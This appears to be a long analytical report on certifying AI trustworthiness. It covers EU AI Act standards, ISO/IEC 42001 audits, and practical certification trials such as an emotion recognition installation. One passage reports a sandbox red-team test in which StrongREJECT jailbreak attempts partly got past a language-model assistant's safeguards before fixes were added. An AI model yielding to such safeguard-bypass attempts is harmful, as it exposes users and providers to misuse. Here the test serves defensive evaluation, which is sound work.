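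The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two providers can judge identical results differently. For example, two hiring tools might each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants under 50 and 26% of those over 50. A provider that has set a maximum difference of three percentage points has to improve its tool, while one that has set a maximum of eight points can accept the difference.

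The second provider would have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when setting its limit. The draft also has annexes on evidence for the criteria and on fundamental rights, and laws against age discrimination would apply. But the company that profits from the tool makes the first judgement about how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and for most Annex III systems no outside assessor reviews that judgement before the tool goes on sale.

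Setting a single figure in the standard would be difficult because the standard covers hiring tools, exam software and medical devices, and an error rate that is tolerable for one could be disastrous for another. More specific standards could set limits for individual uses, like the limits on electricity use for refrigerators, but someone would still have to choose those limits.

A more basic problem is that a system can pose acceptable risks without being trustworthy. The Act is meant to promote trustworthy AI, yet its test for a high-risk system is largely whether the provider has kept risks to health, safety and fundamental rights acceptable. A hiring tool might pass because a recruiter reviews every rejection, even though its rankings are little better than chance and an employer would have no good reason to rely on them. Acceptability also depends on who is asked. An employer that saves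 thousands of hours by using the tool may accept an error rate that applicants would not.

The requirements for accuracy, transparency and human oversight partly address this objection because they go beyond a general judgement about risk. They could show whether a system deserves to be relied on if the standards behind them contained meaningful tests. If the tests were vague, the CE mark would mainly show that the provider itself had judged the system's risks acceptable.

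### A legal minimum and a scale

Unlike the German letter grades, a CE mark is compulsory for the systems it covers and has no levels. It also doesn't allow strength in one area to make up for failure in another, as VDE SPEC 90012 does. Article 10 of the Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful biases in their data and take measures against them, and a provider that fails to do so can't make up for it elsewhere.

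Like any pass/fail mark, the CE mark does not help an employer choose between five hiring tools that all have it. It also leaves out some things the VDE grades cover, such as working conditions in the supply chain.

A voluntary label could complement the CE mark by grading systems above the legal minimum. The grades would need to measure something the mark does not, such as error rates on a common test, or providers would be paying for a second review of the same documents. The label should also come with an explanation of how its grades relate to the law. Otherwise, readers might think a C for transparency means that a system only just complies with the Act, even though the grade and the legal requirement have different criteria.

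Shoppers may think the CE mark means that an EU authority has tested and approved a product. No authority does this for a hiring tool before it is sold, although national authorities can investigate later. A voluntary label based on an independent test has no legal force, but it could be stronger evidence of how a system behaves than the compulsory mark.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

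Standards committees can make some of the value choices that the Act leaves open, such as which differences between groups a provider has to measure. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that the committees are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group objects that companies write rules for their own products in private, including rules meant to protect fundamental rights. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, saying that the public should know which organisations the experts work for, which clients the consultants represent, and what happens in the meetings.

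The complaint has some force because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016. In 2024 the court ruled that the public interest in access to such standards can override the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Commission argues that this ruling applies only to standards cited in the Official Journal, not to drafts or minutes. By the time a standard is cited, the committee has already made the main choices, so access to the final text comes too late for anyone who wanted to influence them.

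The Commission considers the central role of companies justified because they have the technical expertise and will have to apply the standards. Applying the strict conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose much of its knowledge.

The Commission also disputes that industry dominates. According to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results are on a restricted-access platform, the Commission has no official statistics of its own, and "independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since a large company can pay people to attend every meeting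 for years.

Unions and civil society have a real presence. EU law gives four kinds of organisation a special place in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21's work. The table shows their roles and the average yearly EU grants the Commission reports for all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 | Yearly EU grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | Leads the working group on risk, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
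| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

Other groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. These organisations can improve a text by noticing problems that engineers overlook. But the work is long and expensive, as the Commission acknowledges, and the national standards bodies hold the votes on European standards. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), ANEC and a second European consumer group, BEUC, called for changes to the underlying EU regulation, including a clearer distribution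 of roles.

Even a perfectly balanced committee would have no democratic mandate to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The risk management draft leaves that decision to each provider, which is hardly more democratic. The Commission's review offers some protection, and the European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after its citation. These checks work best when a standard clearly contradicts the law, and are less suited to a choice between several defensible definitions of fairness when the law does not specify one.

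The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, initially left the question of secrecy open. Her letter from April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court has not decided whether the public should also have access to minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission subjects standards to meaningful review before approving them. She also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission had told her that the rules of procedure of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, are an internal matter.

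## International standards that certify the organisation

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It partly overlaps with EN 18286, the European quality management standard for the AI Act, but any organisation anywhere that provides, develops or uses AI can adopt it. An independent body can then certify the organisation. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI work, so a certified company can still sell a poor hiring tool.

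### How an AI management system works

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which are numbered and titled as in other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, so a company that already has such a system can extend it to AI.

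| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4, context | Decide what the system covers and whose expectations matter |
| 5, leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6, planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls |
| 7, support | Provide resources, competent staff and records |
| 8, operation | Apply the controls and repeat the assessments |
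| 9, performance evaluation | Monitor results, carry out internal audits and review them |
| 10, improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

The organisation makes most of the important choices under clause 6. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks, and chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. It then compares those controls with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it has not left out a necessary one. The reference controls range from recording where data came from to letting outsiders report harm.

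No reference control is automatically compulsory. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and leaves out. It may leave a control out if, for example, its own risk assessment did not find it necessary. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls, and a buyer who wants to compare them should ask for both statements.

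### Where the certificate's scope ends

The organisation also decides which of its activities the system covers. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced a certification covering four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers of other AWS services could not rely on the certification at the time.

If the scope is one division, "top management" means the people who run that division, so the group's chief executive need not be involved. It can be sensible to start with one product and learn from it before extending the system to others. But a company can also leave its most troublesome product out of scope, and visitors to its website can't tell this from the certification logo.

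### One control, from requirement to evidence

Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system". Verification confirms that a system meets its specification, and validation confirms that it suits its intended use.

| What the company does | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Identifies a risk that the tool rejects qualified applicants | The entry in the risk assessment |
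| Selects control A.6.2.4 | The statement of applicability, with the reason |
| Sets a limit: the tool may wrongly reject at most 30% of qualified applicants | The test plan, including the choice of test data |
| Tests the tool and measures 27% | The test report, with a date and version number |
| Approves the release | The sign-off by the responsible manager |

If the documents agree with each other and with what the developers say in interviews, the auditor records conformity. The standard's guidance suggests basing acceptable values on expert advice and on how well existing non-AI methods perform. But the company chooses the value, and a 30% rejection rate for qualified people is high.

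Suppose a rival sets a limit of 10%, measures 12%, and releases its tool anyway without explanation. Its tool is much better, but the auditor would probably record a nonconformity because the company ignored its own release criteria. The rival could have avoided this by reconsidering the intended use or the performance requirements. The guidance allows this when a system misses its criteria, as long as the company also considers how to address the effects on people.

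This is a reasonable way to audit management, since a company that ignores the limits it sets itself may ignore more important ones later, but it is a poor way to choose between hiring tools.

### How the audits run

A certification audit has two stages. The auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, and then check whether staff follow the procedures. According to AI CERTs, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. These audits are usually shorter and concentrate on changes, internal audits and earlier problems. Before the certificate expires, a recertification audit examines the whole system again.

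AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, meaning that the auditors found no problems in the parts of the management system they examined. This result does not show that the four services' outputs are free of errors.

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for the auditors. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems. It came out in July, after the first AWS certificate was issued.

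Its independence rules bar a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The body may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". VDE sells help with the MISSION KI standard, so under these rules it could not certify a client that bought that help.

Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, 24 hours of audit training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. A year of AI experience is probably enough to check that a test plan exists and that developers followed it, but it may not be enough to notice that the test data do not represent the applicants the tool will be used on. The team as a whole must therefore also know about data quality, bias and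 the technologies the client uses.

Clients may withhold confidential material, including source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can still audit the system adequately. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. An organisation could therefore earn a certificate without showing its code or data to anyone outside.

### Uptake

An authoritative count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find. The usual source is the ISO Survey, a yearly count of management system certificates. According to GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025), the 2024 survey covered 16 standards, including the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, with 96,709 certificates, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The next edition, announced in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, counts accredited certificates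 that were valid on 31 December 2025 and may provide the first official figure.

The small number of accredited certifiers suggests that the market is young. In November 2025, the British certifier BSI (2025) announced that it was the first body UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The Dutch accreditation body had already accredited it. Canada's accreditation body had approved its first certifier by September 2025. A year later, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

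### What the certificate does not establish

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Readers need this reminder because a customer could easily take a description like AWS's, which called its certificate a "certification for AI services", to mean that someone had tested the four services and found them trustworthy.

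The standard requires policies, roles and risk controls rather than assessing a single tool (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). It therefore sets no maximum accident rate for a vehicle or minimum accuracy for a diagnostic tool. The guidance lists fairness as one of several possible objectives, and a company that adopts it still decides what fairness means and how to measure it.

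The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. A certified company must determine which outside issues affect its management system, which can include legal requirements, and must commit to meeting the requirements that apply. But the auditor does not check a hiring tool against Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The standard also requires companies to identify risks that help or hinder their own AI objectives. They must consider the consequences for individuals and society too, but starting from the company's objectives helps explain why the European Commission found the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

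ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, which Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published in May 2026 as *Information technology* (2026). Its new number includes the letters "EN", which may confuse buyers because those letters alone do not give it the legal effect that EN 18286 has.

### A robotaxi crash and an invented robot company

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to get more information from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of robots, vehicles and other machines. It splits clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor first judges conformity, then gives scores from 0 to 4 for how well the practice is documented, carried out, monitored, improved and coordinated with the rest of the system. The assessor also records which part of the system any weakness is in, such as sensing, control or human supervision.

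The method was applied to a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The software had inadequate information about the pedestrian's location, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also found faults in how Cruise reported the incident.

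The analysis is a reconstruction from public documents, not an audit of Cruise. Only 51 of the 159 questions could be answered, and 50 of those answers showed nonconformities. This is to be expected from crash investigations, which look for failures and rarely mention routine work that went well. Cruise could not have had a certificate at the time, because the standard came out two months later. The case therefore isn't an example of a certified company with an unsafe vehicle.

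Still, the incident shows how a company could have strong evidence for control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 and an unsafe car. The decision to pull over was in the control software. Suppose a robotaxi company writes a test plan with 500 crash scenarios, runs them all, meets its release criteria and records every approval. If no scenario includes a person trapped under the car, the company could have excellent records for the control, and the car would still drive off with someone underneath. An auditor with the right engineering background might notice the missing scenario, but the standard does not list the scenarios a robotaxi has to pass.

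The paper's other case, an invented company called Meridian Robotics, comes closer to showing this gap. Meridian runs a fleet of mobile robots, and Surve and colleagues wrote a full set of management records for it. The company has an independent emergency stop and tested stopping distances. But it does not monitor how well its AI models perform in use, and it has not fully checked a perception model from a supplier. It also leaves the fleet's communication network outside the scope of its management system, although the network carries the robots' stop commands.

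Meridian conformed on 143 (90%) of the 159 questions. Only 49 (34%) of those practices reached the paper's "high assurance" category, which requires an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Under four other scoring rules, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

Seven of the remaining findings were major nonconformities, which a company normally has to correct before it gets a certificate. Correcting them would not by itself improve the 94 practices that conformed but fell short of high assurance. These numbers are not a guide to real companies, because the company, the questions and the scoring rules were invented for the paper, and the paper does not test whether independent assessors would agree on the scores. The example does show that a practice can satisfy a clause with very little evidence that it works.

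### A vocabulary without a threshold

In their 2020 overview of trustworthiness, ISO and IEC described it both as an ongoing process in an organisation and as a requirement for a system. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with the process. For the system, the overview referred to SQuaRE, a family of software standards that divide quality into named characteristics: eight for a software product, five for its quality in use and fifteen for data. ISO and IEC warned that the data model did not cover bias and that the standards might need extending for AI.

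ISO/IEC 25059 is such an extension, and ISO and IEC are revising it. The draft, published in Germany as DIN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), has separate models for products, quality in use and AI services. Its product characteristics include functional correctness, robustness, transparency, environmental sustainability, and users' ability to control the system and intervene in its operation.

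A list like this is useful because a buyer and a supplier who both say "robust" may mean different things. But judging a system also requires choosing a measure and deciding which result is good enough. For example, a speech recognition system might get 5% of words wrong in a quiet room and 12% wrong in a noisy street. Under the quality model, this is a robustness problem, and a test measures the error rates. Whether 12% is acceptable depends on whether the system is writing subtitles for a cooking programme or transcribing emergency calls. A general quality model therefore has to leave the limit open, as the European draft on risk management does.

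The 2020 overview left levels of trustworthiness outside its scope, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply them either. Its guidance refers companies to ISO/IEC 25059 for help in defining performance criteria, and illustrates how to set one with the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases:

F1 = 2 × correct hits ÷ (2 × correct hits + false alarms + missed cases)

A fraud filter that catches 80 of 100 frauds and wrongly flags 20 honest payments scores 160 ÷ 200, or 0.8. The company itself decides whether to expect 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, so it can use both standards correctly even if no one outside it has set a minimum score.

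### The case for certifying organisations

The best argument for certifying organisations is that a company's processes last longer than any one version of its product. If a company updates its hiring tool every month, it will release 36 versions in three years, and a test of the first version is direct evidence only about that version. Over the same period, a management certificate requires an initial audit and two surveillance audits before renewal. If auditors have repeatedly confirmed that the company tests each version before release, a buyer has some reason to expect that it also tested version 30, but still won't know the result of that test.

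Testing a system also cannot establish everything that makes it worth relying on. A test of a fraud filter does not show whether anyone will read complaints next year, or whether the company will demand corrections from a supplier whose model fails. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for both. Its guidance covers monitoring for drift, which can show when a system needs retraining. The standard also applies to organisations that use AI, so a hospital could get a certificate for how it uses diagnostic software it bought.

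Organisations change too. The person who insisted on proper testing may leave a month after the auditors' visit, and the next visit may be eleven months away. Renewing the certification helps, but some recertifications promised under earlier trust labels did not take place.

Combining the two kinds of certificate would be better than using either alone, and ISO/IEC 42006 allows this. A product certification scheme can accept the management certificate as evidence instead of repeating the same checks. For the hiring tool, the product certifier could then spend its time measuring error rates for different groups of applicants against a limit the company did not choose. The management auditors would check that the company reports each new version and sends it for retesting when the scheme requires it.

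## What happened when researchers tried to certify real systems

Few public accounts describe an AI trustworthiness assessment from start to finish. Görge, Haedecke and colleagues (2025) note "a lack of extensive practical experience in evaluating different AI systems" in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments*. Two of the four editors had helped write the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, one of the most detailed checklists available.

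In the fullest public trial of that catalogue, three Austrian researchers assessed software that recognises emotions in faces, which an artist used in a film installation, and in 2025 they could not certify it. They then rebuilt the software, and in 2026 they passed the new version on the two dimensions they examined.

### How the catalogue works

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions. The assessor first describes the system and its boundary with the surrounding software, then carries out a protection needs analysis to remove the dimensions with a low need. MISSION KI later borrowed this analysis.

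The assessor splits each remaining dimension into risk areas. Reliability has five: ordinary inputs, disturbed inputs such as noisy images, inputs the system was never meant to handle, estimates of uncertainty, and changes after release. For each area, the assessor lists the risks, sets objectives, and chooses criteria for judging whether the system meets those objectives.

The second half of the procedure runs in the opposite direction, starting with the developer documenting its measures, which may concern the data, the model, the software around the model, or daily operation. The assessor judges whether these measures satisfy the criteria in each risk area, then in each dimension, and finally across all dimensions. The assessor may accept a gap in meeting the criteria if it is reasonably small and unavoidable, for example because more transparency would help attackers.

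The catalogue contains no general pass marks. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of setting them with the BLEU score for translation software, which compares a machine's translation with a human's on a scale from 0 to 100. One German recommendation is a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Whoever applies the catalogue therefore has to choose and justify a threshold for each application.

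Assessors may rely on the developer's test reports or run their own tests. Poretschkin and colleagues consider the assessors' own tests stronger evidence, and the emotion recognition system shows why.

### A film that watches its audience

The installation, RIOT, is a film by the artist Karen Palmer about a dangerous riot. A visitor stands in front of the screen while a webcam takes pictures of their face. Software called EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

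Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, chose this system because its code was public, its documentation looked good, and the model was part of a real application. Emotion recognition is also a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, although passing the catalogue has no legal force under the Act. The table shows their protection needs analysis.

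| Dimension | Need | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | The system processes faces, but has little effect on people's rights |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | It briefly influences what visitors perceive |
| Transparency | Low | Opacity hardly affects safety or usefulness |
| Reliability | Medium | Mistakes spoil the experience but do no major harm |
| Safety and security | Low | A malfunction would not injure anyone or cost much |
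| Data protection | Medium | It uses live images of faces |

Four dimensions therefore needed a full assessment. The researchers examined only reliability and fairness, to keep the work manageable.

The team's first problem was that nobody had written documentation for certification, so they collected code repositories, articles, a video and a TED talk and treated them all as the system's documentation. Even with open code, they could not find out which trained model the installation used or which emotions its developers had chosen, so they had to make assumptions about both.

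The second problem was that the developers no longer worked on the system. The lead developer answered questions, but some details had become unclear after several years. Assessors normally report gaps for the developers to fix, but here they could only decide whether the system was certifiable as it stood.

The assessors found that the system was reliable enough within its scope and could be certified after improvements to testing and documentation. They were more critical of its fairness, because the developers had defined neither the groups to compare nor a metric for comparing them, and there was too little analysis of possible bias.

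Autischer and colleagues found that the catalogue's detail made it hard to overlook anything important, but they also complained that some questions were nearly duplicates and that there was little guidance on how to answer them. The catalogue focuses entirely on documentation and never directly addresses the code. That may suit a company with trade secrets, but it leaves an assessor dependent on what the developer chose to write down.

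### The rebuilt system

In their second attempt, reported in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took on the role of the missing developers themselves. They first reconstructed the old model from its published descriptions and results as a baseline, then built an improved version.

The reconstruction may not be a very close copy. The researchers reported in 2025 that the original model had 15,640 trainable parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and they report about 1,700 for the 2026 baseline. They acknowledge that the two may behave differently in some cases, but consider this acceptable because they were studying the certification process.

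The researchers trained the baseline on two collections of face images, FER-2013 and the Extended Cohn-Kanade dataset. For the improved model, they added a third, RAF-DB, and made altered copies of the images to imitate poor lighting, blur, headbands, hair and head coverings. They also enlarged the network and changed how they trained it.

| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
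| Images including altered copies | Not given | 259,930 |
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by gender, race and age | Not measured | Measured |

Accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points, but the two models were evaluated on different images. The earlier model was scored on validation images from the two older collections, and the later one on a test set drawn from the new mixture, in which the researchers had also halved the number of calm faces. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier images. Running both models on the same test set would have shown whether it did.

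### What the documents had missed

The original documentation reported the model's accuracy and which emotions it confused with one another, but not its confidence. When the researchers measured confidence on the baseline, it was about 27%, even for correct answers. Assigning equal probability to each of the four emotions would give 25%.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, gave the same picture. For probabilities p₁ to p₄, it is

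H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one emotion and has a maximum of ln 4, about 1.386, when all four are equally likely. The baseline's entropy was 1.38. The baseline was still right more than half the time because the software picks the emotion with the highest probability, however small its lead.

Autischer and colleagues conclude that such a model is not dependable. This is the main evidence for their view that testing can reveal problems an assessment based only on documents would miss.

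The finding is real, but it may be weaker evidence about the model's reliability than the researchers suggest. They trained the baseline with a method that rewards the right proportions between its four output scores and ignores their size. If the scores for one face are 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the first emotion about 27%. Multiplying all four scores by 30 raises this to 79% without changing the chosen emotion. If the researchers calculated confidence this way, much of the apparent uncertainty could come from the scale of the scores. The improved model's training method directly rewards a high probability for the correct emotion, so its higher confidence is expected.

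Calibration, meaning whether confidence matches accuracy, matters more. If a well-calibrated model labels 100 faces with 80% confidence each, about 80 of the labels are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those gaps, weighted by group size.

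Autischer and colleagues do not report a calibration error, but the error can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. If their confidence figures are averages over all predictions, the baseline was underconfident by about 27 percentage points, and the improved model was overconfident by 10.5. The improved model's confidence almost equals its accuracy on its training images, 78.75%, which suggests that it assigns as much confidence to its predictions for new faces as for faces it was trained on.

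That is an improvement, but a less impressive one than the jump from 27% to 78.7% suggests. The catalogue lists unrealistic uncertainty estimates as one of its five risk areas for reliability, so a stricter assessor could have recorded a gap here. Overconfidence does little harm in an art installation, but a hospital that sends doctors only the cases the model is unsure about would miss some of the model's mistakes.

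### Fair enough for whom?

The original image collections contained no information on race, gender or age, so the researchers used software called FairFace to estimate these characteristics from the photographs. The estimates showed that white people were heavily overrepresented in the baseline's data. The researchers could then measure the improved model's accuracy for each group.

| Group | Accuracy of the improved model |
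|---|---|
| Female | 69.78% |
| Male | 66.22% |
| Caucasian | Nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Aged 0 to 69 | Over 68% |
| Aged 70 and over | 45.61% |

The researchers accepted the gaps of 3.56 points between the genders and 7.85 points between the racial groups, but they do not explain where the acceptable range ends. FairFace also makes mistakes, and random mistakes would tend to make groups look more alike than they are.

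The model does much worse on older people, getting more than half of their expressions wrong, and its accuracy for them is over 22 points lower than for younger people. The researchers found no additional training images for this group and argue that older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. This is a defensible decision about one artwork, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the gaps are acceptable "across all tested categories".

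The model passed on reliability because its result of 68.19% was above the minimum of 60%, which the researchers also do not explain. It would have failed if the minimum had been 70%. The catalogue's flexibility is reasonable only if assessors justify such limits, preferably before they see the results.

The researchers therefore had good grounds to say that the model had improved, but weaker grounds to say that it had passed. They also state that they were assessing their own system. They had still not assessed data protection or autonomy and control, both of which they had rated as medium needs in 2025, so they could not complete the catalogue's final step, in which the assessor weighs all the relevant dimensions together. Data protection is an awkward omission because the installation films its visitors' faces.

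### A Swiss scheme and a European sandbox

Other teams have tested parts of the process on systems closer to everyday use.

In Switzerland, Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certification company CertX worked on a scheme from November 2022 to December 2024, according to ZHAW's *certAInty*. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Frischknecht-Gruber, Forster and colleagues, explains how they turned 38 standards, laws and guidelines into objectives, each with one or more ways to demonstrate compliance. To meet the objective of defining performance metrics, for example, the applicant has to choose metrics for each task, state the expected results and justify the choice.

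The version they describe has 139 objectives and 260 ways to demonstrate compliance. The team also evaluated 95 technical methods and selected 50 for practical testing, partly based on running time and the computing power required. The team tried its workflow and methods on two image recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites.

The trial shows that the tools can run on real systems, but Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues do not say whether either system would have earned a certificate. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy. Leaving out fairness is a serious omission for a skin lesion classifier, which may work less well on some skin colours than on others.

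The 2026 trial by EUSAIR, an EU project, had a more concrete result. It was part of a pilot for the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which providers test systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani et al., 2026) describes the trial, which tested an assistant from an Italian start-up. The assistant uses a language model to help companies write data protection impact assessments in English, French or Italian.

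The team consisted of a technical tester from a Luxembourg research institute, EUSAIR's legal experts, and a product manager and a developer from the start-up. EUSAIR stood in for the authority. The tester used StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and a custom test of how well the assistant completed its task with different models and languages.

Some of the attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and the assistant resisted better in a later run. A repair like this was impossible in the first emotion recognition study. However, Buscemi and colleagues publish no success rates, so readers can't tell how much the assistant improved. If the second run used the same attacks, the developers may have learned to block those in particular. The results went into an appendix to EUSAIR's official report. The assistant did not receive a certificate and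 was not supposed to receive one.

| System | Assessors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original emotion recognition system | Three researchers, without active developers | Not certifiable on fairness; reliability needed better tests and documents |
| Rebuilt emotion recognition model | The same three, who had also built it | Passed on reliability and fairness |
| Skin lesion classifier and vehicle detector | A university team working with a certification company | Methods tried out, no published verdict |
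| Assistant for data protection assessments | A technical tester and legal experts, with the provider's staff | Weakness found and reduced, no pass or fail |

In *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, Brogle, Kallina and colleagues (2025) present a pilot in the financial industry. They want third parties to certify whole systems until legislation catches up. Tailoring the criteria to one industry should make them more relevant, but each new industry then needs its own experts and criteria.

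Z-Inspection, an initiative headed by Roberto Zicari, brings together experts from medicine, ethics, law and computer science. Its healthcare cases include software that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The experts discuss the ethical tensions they find and make recommendations. Their discussion can reveal problems that a checklist would miss, but it is hard to turn into a grade that another group would reproduce.

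### Hours, skills and access

A small company will want to know what an assessment costs, but these trials don't provide a good estimate. Autischer and colleagues call the catalogue time-consuming but do not say how many hours they spent. The Swiss team, the EUSAIR team and DFKI, in its medical trials for MISSION KI, do not give hours or costs.

The Swiss scheme lists 260 ways to demonstrate compliance, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. If each took an hour, an assessor would need 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. The total could be lower, because some would not apply to a given system, or higher, because others, such as testing a model against attacks, could take days. Even the lower end of this range might be too much for a chatbot that a start-up sells for a few hundred euros a month.

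Automation can reduce the cost of repeating an assessment. The Swiss team built a pipeline that reruns its tests whenever somebody changes the model's code or data. But 62 of the scheme's 139 objectives concern human oversight, which the team found difficult to automate. Software can test accuracy on blurred images more easily than it can test whether a tired nurse would notice a wrong diagnosis and feel able to overrule it.

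An assessment also needs several kinds of expertise. A lawyer reading the original emotion recognition documents would probably not have asked about entropy, and an engineer might not know which differences between groups the law forbids. In the EUSAIR pilot, technical, legal and domain experts drew different conclusions from the same results. This is a good reason to include all of them, although it makes the assessment more expensive.

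Access to the developers seems to matter even more than open code. The researchers could read all of EmoPy's code but still did not know which model the installation ran. The Italian start-up's developer, by contrast, could explain the assistant and change it during the assessment. Access to data is just as important. The researchers could not measure fairness at first because they had no demographic information, and a lack of older faces kept them from fixing the problem they eventually found.

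The drawback of close cooperation is that the provider may influence which tests take place. Buscemi and colleagues point out that a provider can make an assessment look favourable by leaving tests out. Their software lists the selected tests in the report so that an authority can see what is missing. That helps an expert reader, but someone who sees only a label would not notice, for example, that nobody had tested the assistant in Italian.

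### If two assessors disagree

The emotion recognition, Swiss and EUSAIR teams report no second, independent assessment of any system, so their results cannot show how often two assessors would give the same grade.

The emotion recognition system comes closest to having been assessed twice. The same three researchers, using the same catalogue, judged in 2025 that it performed well enough and in 2026, from different evidence, that its reconstructed baseline was not dependable. The reconstruction makes the comparison imperfect, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on whether the assessor reads a report or runs a test.

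Assessors can disagree before any testing begins. The researchers rated the installation's need for transparency as low, so they skipped that dimension. Another assessor could argue that visitors should understand how a machine judges their emotions, rate the need as medium, and find serious gaps. Buscemi and colleagues found a related problem in their software, which uses a language model to turn questionnaire answers into a profile of the system. The profile sometimes named the wrong sector or left out affected groups, so users have to check it before they select tests.

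Assessors who agree on every measurement can still disagree on the result. The table applies four possible rules to the improved emotion recognition model. The researchers used only the first, and the other three are invented.

| Rule | Measured result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% accuracy overall | 68.19% | Pass |
| At least 60% accuracy in every age group | 45.61% for people aged 70 and over | Fail |
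| At most 10 points between racial groups | 7.85 points | Pass |
| Confidence within 5 points of accuracy | 10.5 points apart | Fail |

An assessor could defend any of these rules under the catalogue. As a checklist, the catalogue would still direct attention to the right risks, but whether the model passed would depend on the assessor.

Measured accuracy also depends partly on which images happen to be in the test set. Suppose the set contained 57 people aged 70 or over and the model got 26 right, or 45.61%. The margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 points, so a second assessor using 57 different faces could easily measure 40% or 55%.

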